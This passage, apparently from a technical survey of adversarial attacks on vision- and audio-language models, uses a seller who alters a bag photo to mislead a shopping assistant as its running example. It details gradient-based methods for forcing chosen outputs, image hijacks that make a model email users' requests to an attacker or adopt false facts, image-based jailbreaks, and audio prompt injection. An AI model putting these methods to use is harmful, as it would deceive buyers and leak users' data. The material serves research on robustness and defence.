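| Zhao and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box | Not classified |
| Liu and colleagues | Gray-box | Black-box | Gray-box |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Black-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| Wang and colleagues | Not classified | Black-box | Gray-box |
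| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box or gray-box | Black-box or gray-box |
| Jain and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box | Gray-box |

Both departures from the majority have some logic. A reply gives the attacker information, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue. An attacker who picks CLIP because many VLMs contain it is also using knowledge, though of how developers generally build VLMs rather than of the particular victim. Liu and colleagues apply their rule even to the attack on Bard, a closed product whose weights the attackers never had.

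How a survey defines white-box, gray-box and black-box access strongly affects how many attacks it counts in each category. In their section on adversarial attacks, Liu and colleagues cite ten white-box works, seven gray-box and one black-box, with one work counted twice. Jain and colleagues sorted 65 works into 36 black-box, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 with mixed access. Their survey is newer and includes jailbreaks and poisoning, so the definitions don't explain the whole difference. Still, these two counts don't establish that the field moved from gray-box to black-box attacks. A success rate "under black-box access" is also hard to interpret unless the researchers state which models the attacker had and what the victim model returned.

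### When the attacker doesn't know the question

The seller uploads the photo before any buyer has asked about it, so even with all the model's weights, the seller can't compute the loss for the buyer's actual question. An attack computed for "What is this bag made of?" may fail when a buyer asks "Would this survive rain?" Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Cui and colleagues that attacks on an image work less well when the question is about content other than what the attack targets.

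Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, studied a targeted form of this problem, in which they tried to make a VLM answer "unknown" to every question about one altered photo. They chose that word because it is a rare answer to questions about images, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer matched it exactly. The attacker had full access to the model's weights and a budget of 16/255. They attacked BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and OpenFlamingo using photos from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The prompts asked the models to classify the photo, caption it or answer questions about it.

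The simplest method runs PGD on a single question. A better one samples from several questions, so that the photo has to work for all of them. CroPA, the attack that Luo and colleagues proposed, also adds a competing change to the questions:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\tau}\ L\big(f(x+\delta,\; q+\tau),\ \text{"unknown"}\big)$$

The change δ to the photo makes "unknown" more probable, while the algorithm's change τ to the vectors representing the question's words makes it less probable. The photo therefore has to work with a range of altered questions, including some with vectors that no sentence would produce. During the test, the attacker uses only δ.

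Photos computed on one question worked poorly on other questions. Using five questions instead of one helped considerably, but the gains beyond ten were small. CroPA did better than the simpler methods on all three models, regardless of the number of questions. The target also mattered. "Metaphor" was much easier to force than "not sure", even though "not sure" is a more natural answer to a question about a photo.

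*Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproducibility study, confirmed CroPA's advantage over simpler methods. *CroPA++* proposes improvements and identifies practical weaknesses of such attacks: they are sensitive to the starting noise, generalise poorly to other images and need a lot of computation.

QAVA, the untargeted attack by Zhang, Xie and colleagues that disturbs the connector's output, uses questions unrelated to the photo. It measures the disturbance as a squared difference and doesn't run the language model. The researchers tested it on 32 photos with 50 questions each, using InstructBLIP with the language model Vicuna-7B and a budget of 8/255. The score compares the model's answer to each question with answers from ten people, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

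| What the attack changes | Questions used to compute it | Score on the 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photo) | None | 78.0 |
| The final answer | 1 of the 50 | 57.1 |
| The final answer | 25 unrelated questions | 54.5 |
| The final answer | All 50 | 42.4 |
| The connector's output (QAVA) | 10 unrelated questions | 44.9 |

QAVA came within 2.5 points of an attack computed with every question known in advance, and took 387 seconds instead of 7,788. Using just one unrelated question worked nearly as well, with a score of 45.7, so the benefit seems to come mainly from attacking the connector rather than from the number of questions. On VizWiz, which has one question per photo, QAVA lowered the score from 33.1 to 10.7, and an attack computed for the actual question lowered it to 10.5.

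Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they cannot explain why irrelevant questions work. The reason may be that the connector passes only 32 vectors to the language model, so a change that badly distorts them damages the answer to almost any question. Scores fell less for yes/no questions, from 94.3 to 73.8, than for open questions other than counting, from 67.0 to 22.1. A buyer who asks "Is it canvas?" would be more likely to get a correct answer than one who asks what the bag is made of.

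The seller wants the assistant to answer "leather" to one kind of question and to answer the rest correctly. Neither experiment matches this aim. A bag that the assistant calls "unknown" in every reply won't sell, and random errors about its size or colour would lead to returns. The seller could attack the encoder alone without knowing the question, but if the attack makes the photo resemble a particular leather handbag, the assistant may also report that handbag's colour and shape.

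### System prompts, resizing and compression

The assistant usually receives a system prompt before the buyer's question, in which the marketplace tells it how to behave. The marketplace may, for example, tell it to mention a material only if the seller's description confirms it. This text also affects the gradient. The seller could treat it like an unknown question and compute the photo using several plausible system prompts. A system prompt often stays the same for all buyers, so the seller needs to find it out only once. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who extracted system prompts from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and turned them into jailbreaks.

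The marketplace also processes the photo before the model receives it. Suppose it halves the photo's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. If the seller raised the values of two pixels in a block by 8 and lowered the other two by 8, the average doesn't change, so the processing removes the pattern. If the seller raised all four by 8, the average also rises by 8 and the change reaches the model. A seller who knows the method can therefore design the pattern in two-by-two blocks. If the marketplace shrinks photos by a different factor, it will average pixels from neighbouring blocks of the pattern together and weaken it.

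If the seller doesn't know the method, they can average the loss over several plausible ones:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(r_i(x+\delta),\, q),\ \text{"leather"}\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is one way of resizing and compressing the photo. The pattern has to work reasonably well under all of them, which usually leaves less room to optimise it for any one. Attackers face a similar problem with physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe stickers that have to fool a road sign classifier from different distances and angles and in different light.

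Compression often removes fine detail that people hardly notice, which may make up most of a small perturbation, but some attacks survive it. Jain and colleagues report that images from Shadowcast, a poisoning attack, remained effective after compression. Those images only have to influence a model during training, which is different from changing its answer about one photo. Liu and colleagues describe a case closer to the seller's, in which attackers used CLIP to alter a single image on a web page. The attack sometimes worked on commercial models even though they received the image as a small part of a screenshot.

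### Borderline cases

An API (a service through which programs send requests to a model) may return token probabilities along with its text. Vassilev and colleagues would call its users black-box attackers, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues would call them gray-box. How much the probabilities help depends on which tokens they cover. If the API returns them only for the words in its answer, the seller can see "canvas" become less probable but not whether "leather" is becoming more probable. This helps with an untargeted attack but much less with a targeted one. If the API also returns the most probable alternatives, the seller can track "leather" once it appears among them.

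A closed product may use a public vision encoder without the company saying so. An attacker who guesses the encoder correctly can compute the same adversarial photo as one who knows it, although by most definitions only the attacker who knows it has gray-box access. An attacker who can send test photos can also check the guess by crafting one photo against each likely encoder and seeing which photo changes the product's answers.

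The QAVA results suggest how much it helps an attacker to guess the target's encoder correctly. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use the same encoder and the same type of connector. Photos crafted on other versions of these models lowered the score of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B from 78.0 to between 43.4 and 48.1, about as far as photos crafted on that model itself (44.9). Zhang, Xie and colleagues call these transfers black-box. On LLaVA, which has a different encoder, the score fell only from 78.3 to between 63.9 and 68.8, even though they had added two techniques to improve transfer. LLaVA also has a different connector and takes larger images, so the encoder may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

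A shared encoder helped far less when the target was an exact word. Luo and colleagues crafted photos on either BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP and tested them on the other, and the success rate for the target word "unknown" was about 10%. Between models with very different architectures, it was close to zero. Their method used gradients through the whole model, so an attack aimed at the shared encoder might have transferred better.

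A company may also fine-tune an open-weight VLM on its own data and keep the new weights private. The attacker then knows the architecture and has an earlier version of the weights, which NIST's terms class as gray-box access. InstructBLIP is a useful test case because its developers started from BLIP-2 and retrained only the connector. On the version that uses the language model FlanT5-XL, photos crafted on InstructBLIP itself lowered the score from 74.5 to 34.3. Photos crafted on the corresponding BLIP-2 lowered it to 45.6, which is 72% of the drop. With the larger FlanT5-XXL, the share was 74%. These figures come from an untargeted attack using only 32 photos. If a company also retrained the vision encoder, the attacker's copy would probably be less useful.

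## White-box attacks: steering the output with gradients

For a seller who has all the assistant's weights, both attack goals become optimisation problems. Let $y_1,\dots,y_m$ be the tokens of a correct answer, such as "The bag is canvas", and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the tokens of the answer the seller wants. For a single photo $x$ and question $q$, the objectives that Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, set out are:

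$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, q,\, x+\delta)\\[4pt]
\text{targeted:}\quad & \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log p\,(t_l \mid t_{<l},\, q,\, x+\delta)
\end{aligned}$$

The untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct answer, and the targeted attack lowers the loss on the answer the attacker chose. The loss has a term for each token, calculated given the tokens before it. To score the third token of the target, the attacker gives the model the first two target tokens as if the model had already written them, which is called teacher forcing. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that tracing the gradient through the text the model writes itself is slow, because the model has to produce each token before it can start the next. With teacher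 forcing, a single pass through the model scores all the tokens.

The later terms matter only if the model has produced the earlier words of the target. If the assistant starts its answer with "Canvas", a high probability of "leather" after "This bag is full-grain" no longer helps the seller.

An untargeted attacker can concentrate on whichever token of the correct answer is easiest to make unlikely, while a targeted attacker has to make every token of the target answer likely. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens with a probability of 90% each, so the whole answer has a probability of 59%. Lowering just one token's probability to 0.1% reduces the whole answer's probability to 0.07%. However, even when the loss on one correct wording is high, the model may still give the correct answer in other words, so researchers have to check the answers as well as the loss.

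### One step back to the pixels

The weights of the connector $M$ and the language model supply the part of the gradient that the encoder alone can't provide. If $v$ are again the encoder's vectors and $u = M(v)$ those that the language model receives, then

$$\nabla_x L = J_I(x)^{\top}\, J_M(v)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L$$

The calculation starts at the answer, where the language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the target. Suppose the first target token is "Leather", with a probability of 2%, while "Canvas" has 90%. The gradient is then −0.98 for "Leather" and +0.90 for "Canvas", so the loss falls if the score for "Leather" rises or the score for "Canvas" falls.

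The seller's software carries these numbers back through the layers of the language model to the 576 vectors that represent the photo. It calculates how much a small increase in each number in those vectors would change the loss. It then carries these effects back through the connector and the encoder to calculate the same effect for each of the 338,688 pixel values.

If a pixel value of 120 has a gradient of −0.004, a PGD step of 1/255 raises it to 121. Another pixel value with a gradient of only +0.0001 still falls by 1.

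### The probability of a whole sentence

Suppose the seller wants an answer of ten tokens and has raised the probability of each to 50%. If the assistant chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, the whole string appears with a probability of

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. With 90% for each token, it is still only 35%. To get the complete string 90% of the time, the seller needs about 99% for each token, because $0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.99$. In terms of the loss, the sum over the ten tokens has to fall from 6.9 to 0.1.

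Many models can also run in a mode that always picks the most probable token. If each token in the sentence has a probability just above 50%, the photo produces the sentence every time in this mode, but only about once in a thousand attempts when tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities. A reported success rate for an exact string therefore depends on how the model picked its tokens.

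Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, built this observation into their loss. Let $z_l^{(k)}$ be the score of token $k$ at position $l$. They minimised

$$\sum_{l} \max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{k \neq t_l} z_l^{(k)} - z_l^{(t_l)}\Big\}$$

The inner difference is negative when the target token scores higher than every other token. Once its lead exceeds the margin κ, its term stops changing, and the optimiser works on the target tokens that have not yet reached that margin.

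### From captions to chosen sentences

Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning model that predates today's VLMs. It combines a convolutional network (CNN), which extracts features from the image, with a recurrent network (RNN), which writes the caption word by word. They took 1,000 photos from MS-COCO and gave each a target caption that the model had written for a different photo, which ensured that the model could produce it. The new caption matched the target exactly in 95.8% of attacks. When the caption only had to contain one to three chosen keywords, 96.0% to 97.5% of attacks succeeded.

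The captioning attack kept the total change to each image small, without capping the change to individual pixels. The average change was about 1.1 when converted to the scale Carlini and Wagner used for their attacks on Inception v3. They needed 0.96 to reach an average target label on the same type of network, so forcing a whole caption apparently took little more change than forcing a single label. The comparison is rough because the photos and methods differed. The captions were also short sentences in a style the model already used, which are easier to force than arbitrary statements.

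In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein tested both goals on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder and nine billion weights. For the untargeted goal, they used the CIDEr score to measure how closely captions matched human-written ones. CIDEr counts shared word sequences and gives rare sequences more weight. A targeted attack counted as a success only if the output contained the complete target sentence. All the attacks below took 500 gradient steps.

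| Budget | Untargeted: caption score (84.0 before the attack) | Targeted: "Please reset your password" | Targeted: "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 9.6 | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| 4/255 | 1.7 | 100% | 83.8% |

Human captions assigned to the wrong photos score about 3.0, so at 4/255 the model's captions were no better than captions of other pictures. The longer sentence was much harder to force at the smaller budget. With only two targets, it's unclear how much of the difference is due to length and how much to content.

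The number of steps also mattered. In a smaller test on 100 photos at 1/255, ten steps lowered the caption score to 38.6, but no targeted attack had succeeded by then. The success rate for targeted attacks rose to 56% after 500 steps and 83% after 5,000. A test stopped after ten steps would have missed the model's vulnerability to targeted attacks.

Later models with standard encoders were no more robust to untargeted attacks. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), which proposes more robust encoders, also reports attacks on the VLM LLaVA when it used its standard CLIP encoder. Attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced the model's caption score on MS-COCO from 126.5 to 5.8, and its accuracy on questions about text in photos from 44% to zero.

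### One image for every request

Schlarmann and Hein optimised each image for one prompt. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, instead wanted images that control a VLM whatever the user asks. They attacked a 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA, optimising each image on a large set of instructions and testing it on others. One kind of image had to make the model answer every request with the same sentence, which invites the user to download a guide from a malicious website. Another had to make it copy the user's request into a command that emails the request to the attacker, and a third had to make it behave as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

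| Budget | Exact sentence | Leaking the user's request | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

The success rate for forcing the exact sentence rose from 0% to 94% when the perturbation budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein had already forced a sentence in half of cases at 1/255, but they used a different model, and their images had to work with only one prompt. The email success rates are lower at 8/255 than at 4/255, although every image permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255. The drop must come from the optimiser, so these rates are best read as lower limits on what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

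The false fact needed a much larger budget because no single string expresses it. Asked which river runs beside the tower, the model should name the Tiber. Bailey and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction $r$ that tells the model to believe the tower is in Rome, and looked for an image that has the same effect as the instruction:

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{q} L\big(f(x', q),\ f(x_0,\, r + q)\big)$$

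Here $x_0$ is an ordinary image, and $f$ gives the probability of every possible token. These probabilities are more informative than the text. For example, the instruction doesn't change the answer to a question about the capital of the United States, but it slightly shifts the probabilities behind that answer. Bailey and colleagues first tried to match the image's embedding to the instruction's, but failed. They attribute this to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions even when their meanings match.

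With no limit on changes to the image, this method reached 85%. The test had only 20 questions, so the 5% at 8/255 is a single answer. The seller similarly wants the assistant to treat the bag as leather in every answer and otherwise behave normally. This may be easier because the language model learned during training that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while its only information about this bag comes from the photo.

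The images were specific to the models used to compute them. One image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together forced the exact sentence in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. Attackers have used the same kind of optimisation to compute images that jailbreak models.

Optimizing an image on many questions takes a lot of computation, and *Attention Hijacking* describes another way to make it work across questions. When a language model produces a token, it draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, which is called attention. Wang and colleagues noticed that when an attack worked on a new question, the model's attention stayed mostly on the image, while in failed attacks the question regained influence. They therefore added a penalty to the targeted loss that applies when the target's tokens draw too little on the image compared with the text.

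They tested this on three VLMs with fixed target responses, such as a refusal to help. The table shows how often the target appeared for the question used in the attack and for questions unrelated to the photo.

| Model | PGD, same question | PGD, unrelated question | Attention Hijacking, same question | Attention Hijacking, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 23.8% | 98.0% | 67.4% |
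| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 1.6% | 88.0% | 66.2% |

Success on the original question is a poor predictor of success on other questions. VMA, another recent method, succeeded 94.4% of the time on InternVL-2.5 with the original question and 0.1% with unrelated ones. The improvement with the penalty supports the attention explanation, but the researchers also changed how the step size shrinks during the attack, which may account for part of the improvement.

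### Attacks on the encoder alone

For a seller who attacks the encoder alone, the two goals become

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x+\delta),\, I(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x+\delta),\, I(x_t)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is a photo of a leather handbag, $D$ measures the distance between two sets of vectors, and δ stays within the budget. VT-Attack, the untargeted method by Wang and colleagues from 2024, uses an objective of the first kind among others. These attacks take much less computation, because a typical encoder has a few hundred million weights and the language model several billion.

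This kind of targeted attack controls the meaning of the output but not its wording. If the vectors match those of the leather handbag, the assistant describes a leather handbag in its usual words, so the seller can't make it produce a particular sentence such as "This bag is full-grain leather."

Chen and colleagues found that fooling an image network doesn't always fool a captioning model that relies on it. They used two standard attacks to make Show-and-Tell's CNN give each of 800 photos a chosen label. Both attacks always succeeded, but the caption mentioned the target in only 22.4% of cases for one attack and 34.5% for the other, even counting broader terms such as "food" for broccoli. The label reflects only part of what the network extracts from a photo, and the caption may depend on the rest.

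Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, went further and matched every vector that reaches the language model. They attacked Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, and needed its encoder and connector but not its language model. Their method, TokRA, takes a source photo and a target photo of the same size. It changes the source so that the vector for each region becomes similar to the vector for the same region of the target:

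$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(u_i(x+\delta),\ u_i(x_t)\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the connector's output for region $i$. Qwen3-VL passes four such sets of vectors to its language model, and TokRA averages over all of them.

The criteria for success were stricter than in most earlier tests. In answer to separate questions about the altered photo, the model had to name the target as the main object, say that the target was present, and say that the source was not. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers for 469 pairs of MS-COCO photos.

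| Budget | The model confirms the target | The model also names it and denies the source |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

Results were similar for the older Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder. At 4/255, the model usually recognized both the new object and the old one. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which it merged the two photos into a single scene, such as the target's tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the source. A seller could face the same problem if the assistant described the bag as canvas with leather panels.

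For comparison, they also attacked the text output, making the model describe the target in answer to one question. This attack's success under the strict rule stayed at about 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, while TokRA reached 72% at 16/255. The text attack did well on the question used to compute it but often failed to make the model deny the source, because its loss doesn't include the source. An attack computed on many questions might have done better, so the comparison somewhat favours TokRA.

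A third method had the opposite weakness. Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack, an untargeted attack on the encoder, to aim for a target. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of answers denying that the source object was present rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model almost never named the target. An attack can therefore succeed at removing one object or inserting another without doing both.

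Zhang and colleagues included Qwen3-VL's own image processing in the gradient calculation but didn't require the altered photos to survive further compression or resizing. Their figures measure how little change is enough when conditions are ideal for the attacker.

### Sound

A recording is also a list of numbers, in speech recognition often 16,000 per second, so an attacker can use gradients to adjust it in the same way. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, which turns speech into text. Until then, the best targeted attack on such systems could only change the transcription to a phrase that sounded similar to the original.

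DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and computes probabilities for the letters, the space and a blank symbol in each frame. To get the text, it merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks. Over four frames, "nnoo", "n–oo" and "nno–" all become "no". The probability of a phrase $t$ is therefore a sum over all the frame sequences π that reduce to it:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to t}\ \prod_{i} p_i(\pi_i \mid x)$$

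Carlini and Wagner lowered the negative logarithm of this sum while keeping the added sound quiet. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and targeted ten random incorrect transcriptions for each. Every attack produced its target transcription exactly. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 decibels below that of the recording, or about 3% of its amplitude. They compare this difference to that between a quiet room and a person talking in it.

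Longer phrases were harder, with each extra character making the added sound about 0.1 decibels louder. The attack could also make five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech, or hide speech so that the recogniser returned nothing. A loss that ignored characters already transcribed correctly, much like the one by Chen and colleagues, reduced the added sound to 38 decibels below the recording. These quieter versions worked reliably only when the recogniser took the most probable symbol in each frame.

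Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on speech recognition mostly uninteresting, since an attacker gains little if "sentence" is transcribed as "sentense". Their own targeted attack took about an hour per recording on one graphics processor, or a few minutes per recording when they processed ten at once. They fed the files directly to the model and didn't test whether the attack still worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker.

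Audio-language models answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions, so the attacker targets the model's answer rather than a transcription. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) used only the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct to compute a single perturbation that works across recordings and speakers. They report consistently high success in producing their chosen outputs, with little audible distortion.

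*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. For each target response, the researchers altered a 15-second clip using 100 user instructions, then tested it on 100 new ones. They adjusted a room-like echo pattern instead of adding noise, so the result sounds like a recording with natural reverberation. A limit on the largest change to any single audio value would be a poor measure of how noticeable such an attack is, because an echo can change many values considerably without sounding suspicious.

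### Video

Zhang and colleagues also tested TokRA on short video clips. Qwen3-VL samples frames from a clip and encodes them in pairs, and the attack changes only those frames. At a budget of 1/255, the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of cases and met all three conditions in 35.9%. Still photos needed a budget of 4/255 for a similar result. This may be because the model treats a photo as a single pair of frames, while in a video the attacker can alter the two frames of each pair differently. The clips and photos also came from different collections, which may explain part of the gap.

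An attacker who alters only some frames has to know which ones the model will sample. Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling rate in the attack and the test, and pointed out that a different rate would select unaltered frames. A service that samples at random could therefore weaken the attack.

There is still little research on sound and video. Jain and colleagues' 2026 survey compares 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video, nine involve audio, and four specifically target video. The survey excludes papers without peer review, so it misses some of the newest attacks. Most attacks on video-language models have been untargeted. According to Zhang and colleagues, the only earlier evidence that an attacker could replace the content of a video with a chosen target was a single example from FMM-Attack, the first attack on such models.

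## Why most early attacks on vision-language models were untargeted

Researchers who present a targeted attack on VLMs often say that most earlier attacks were untargeted. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues wrote that most early attacks on captioning and visual question answering assumed "white-box access or untargeted adversarial goals". Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, say that most existing attacks on VLMs are untargeted. Xie, Bie and colleagues, in *Chain of Attack*, say that many earlier captioning attacks were both white-box and untargeted. None of the three groups gives a count, and all had an interest in stressing how little work on targeted attacks existed, since they were introducing their own.

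Because of the "or" in the 2023 version, a targeted attack that needs the model's weights fits what Zhao and colleagues wrote but contradicts what Xie and colleagues wrote. One of Xie and colleagues' two examples is the 2017 captioning attack by Chen and colleagues, which aimed at chosen captions and keywords. Xie and colleagues also cite that attack as work that relied on human evaluators, but later in the same paper they say it used automatic text metrics.

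The citations in the 2023 paper are also an unreliable sample. Zhao and colleagues cite nine papers as work on visual question answering, but at least two of them, by Bartolo and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, are about answering questions on written passages, without images.

### Checking the claim

Some of the best-known early attacks were untargeted attacks on image-text retrieval, in which a model such as CLIP embeds a photo and a collection of captions and returns the captions closest to the photo. Zhang, Ye and colleagues describe Co-Attack, from 2022, as among the first white-box untargeted attacks on several VLMs, a term they use broadly to include models that match images with text but don't generate text. Co-Attack changes the wording of the caption, then changes the photo's pixels to move its embedding away from that of the altered caption.

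The Set-level Guidance Attack, from 2023, tries to make such photos work on other models too. Collections such as MS-COCO have several captions for each photo, and the attack moves the photo away from all of them at once. It also uses copies of the photo at several sizes. In simplified form, its objective for the photo is

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\ \cos\big(I(r_j(x')),\ E(c_i)\big)$$

where $I$ is the image encoder, $E$ the text encoder, $c_i$ one of the altered captions and $r_j$ one way of resizing the photo. A change that has to work for many captions and sizes depends less on the peculiarities of one model.

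Neither objective contains a target. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of photos for which the correct caption is among the top results. If the correct caption comes first for 90 of 100 photos before the attack and for 20 afterwards, recall at rank one falls from 90% to 20%. Recall doesn't show which captions came first instead. In the marketplace, such an attack could stop the seller's photo from appearing in searches for canvas bags without making it appear in searches for leather ones.

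The survey by Ye and colleagues allows a rough count of each type of attack on models that write text. It lists 28 attacks on VLMs after training, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and labels each as targeted, untargeted, jailbreak or some combination.

| Access, by the survey's definitions | Attacks | Targeted | Untargeted | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 14 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Gray-box | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
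| Black-box | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 9 | 24 | 17 |

Untargeted attacks outnumber targeted ones only if jailbreaks are included. There are 24 untargeted entries and 9 targeted ones, but 16 of the 24 are also jailbreaks, for which the attacker needs a particular behaviour and not just any error. Without the entries marked as jailbreaks, 11 attacks remain. Eight are targeted and eight are untargeted, with five counted as both.

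These totals are approximate. One cell for the targeted goal is blank, and some classifications are debatable, such as marking the verbose images attack as untargeted. The overview also omits Co-Attack and similar retrieval attacks, which would raise the untargeted count.

Eight of the nine targeted attacks are white-box, and the ninth is Zhao and colleagues' own. Every attack in the overview except theirs either had white-box access or was not marked as targeted, which fits the "or" version of the claim. The black-box entries are a weak test, though, because all seven rely on prompts, often with text drawn into an image, and none on computed changes to pixels. Even so, the usual claim fits the record less well than a narrower one, that early researchers did run targeted attacks but rarely without the model's weights.

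A larger survey, by Jain and colleagues, can't show whether most early attacks were untargeted, because it doesn't count targeted and untargeted attacks separately. Jain and colleagues sort their 65 works by access and by what the attack damages. They count 20 attacks on the correctness of answers, 21 on safety rules, 14 on control of the model's behaviour and 11 on training, with one work in two groups. The correctness group includes both targeted and untargeted attacks. The survey also excludes systems without a language model at their core, which leaves out the retrieval attacks and the early captioning models.

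### Possible reasons

Researchers seldom explain why they left out a targeted attack, so most accounts of their reasons are inferences from how they worked.

Existing benchmarks made untargeted attacks convenient because they came with correct answers, so an attacker only had to report how far the score fell. Schlarmann and Hein could use an existing caption score for their untargeted attacks on OpenFlamingo, but for the targeted ones they had to choose sentences and write their own rule for success. Benchmarks can also be adapted for targeted attacks. Zhang, Ye and colleagues did this with a retrieval test by treating the target's caption as the correct answer. On one version of CLIP, the target's caption came first for 14.8% of photos altered with their best method, compared with 0.4% for an attack by Zhao and colleagues. Convenience plausibly influenced earlier researchers, but there is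 no direct evidence that it did.

Researchers had no agreed test for whether a targeted attack on free text had succeeded. Xie and colleagues complain that papers calculated success rates in different ways, and Zhao and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations needed people to judge the answers. This made results hard to compare, but it hardly prevented anyone from trying targeted attacks, since Chen and colleagues had already scored exact captions and keywords in 2017. Untargeted attacks on free text are also hard to score, because an answer can be reworded without changing its meaning.

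Poor transfer is the best-supported explanation. Targeted photos crafted on one model often failed on another because the attacker must place the photo's embedding precisely. When Zhao and colleagues tested photos crafted on public encoders, the similarity between the answers and the target text rose from 0.402 to 0.700 on UniDiffuser, a model that generates both images and text, but only from 0.388 to 0.400 on LLaVA. Poor transfer would also explain why the targeted attacks in the survey are nearly all white-box, but it can't explain why an attacker who had the weights would choose an untargeted goal.

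Research on defences may have favoured untargeted attacks too. Any wrong answer shows that a defence has failed, and untargeted attacks usually need less computation to produce one. *AdPO* (2025), which proposes a way to train more robust VLMs, ran its targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5 for 10,000 steps because such attacks "generally require more iterations". At a budget of 4/255, all of them succeeded against the model with its standard encoder. But *AdPO* covers both goals and calls targeted attacks the much greater threat, so a defence paper need not leave them out. It also appeared years after Co-Attack and doesn't explain why earlier researchers chose untargeted attacks.

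Some researchers consider arbitrary errors harmful enough. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) is unusual in explaining why its approach is mainly untargeted. It says this covers misleading captions, wrong answers and safety-critical perception failures. That argument is reasonable for a model that helps steer a vehicle, since almost any misreading of a stop sign could be dangerous. It doesn't apply to the seller, who gains nothing if the assistant mistakes the bag for an unrelated object.

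### How researchers score a targeted attack

The strictest rule is an exact match. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) states the goal this way:

$$M(x_{\text{adv}},\, t_{\text{in}}) = t_{\text{tar}}$$

Here $M$ is the victim model, $t_{\text{in}}$ the question and $t_{\text{tar}}$ the target text. The paper distinguishes attacks that replace the meaning of the whole image from fine-grained attacks, which target the answer to one question and should leave unrelated content unchanged. Requiring an exact match works for short answers like "leather", but for captions it rejects nearly every paraphrase.

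Keyword rules count an answer as a hit if it contains certain words. They take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they miss synonyms and ignore the rest of the sentence. For example, a rule that looks for "leather" would count "This bag is not leather" as a hit.

To accept paraphrases, Zhao and colleagues compare meanings. They pass the model's answer and the target text through CLIP's text encoder and calculate how similar the two embeddings are:

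$$s = \cos\big(E(f(x', q)),\ E(t)\big)$$

A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, but an attack can fail and still score well above 0. Zhao and colleagues also scored the answers to unaltered photos against randomly chosen target captions, and the averages for six models ranged from 0.388 to 0.461. These scores were probably high partly because both texts were short English descriptions of a scene. An attack that reaches 0.50 is therefore only about 0.04 to 0.11 above the averages for unaltered photos.

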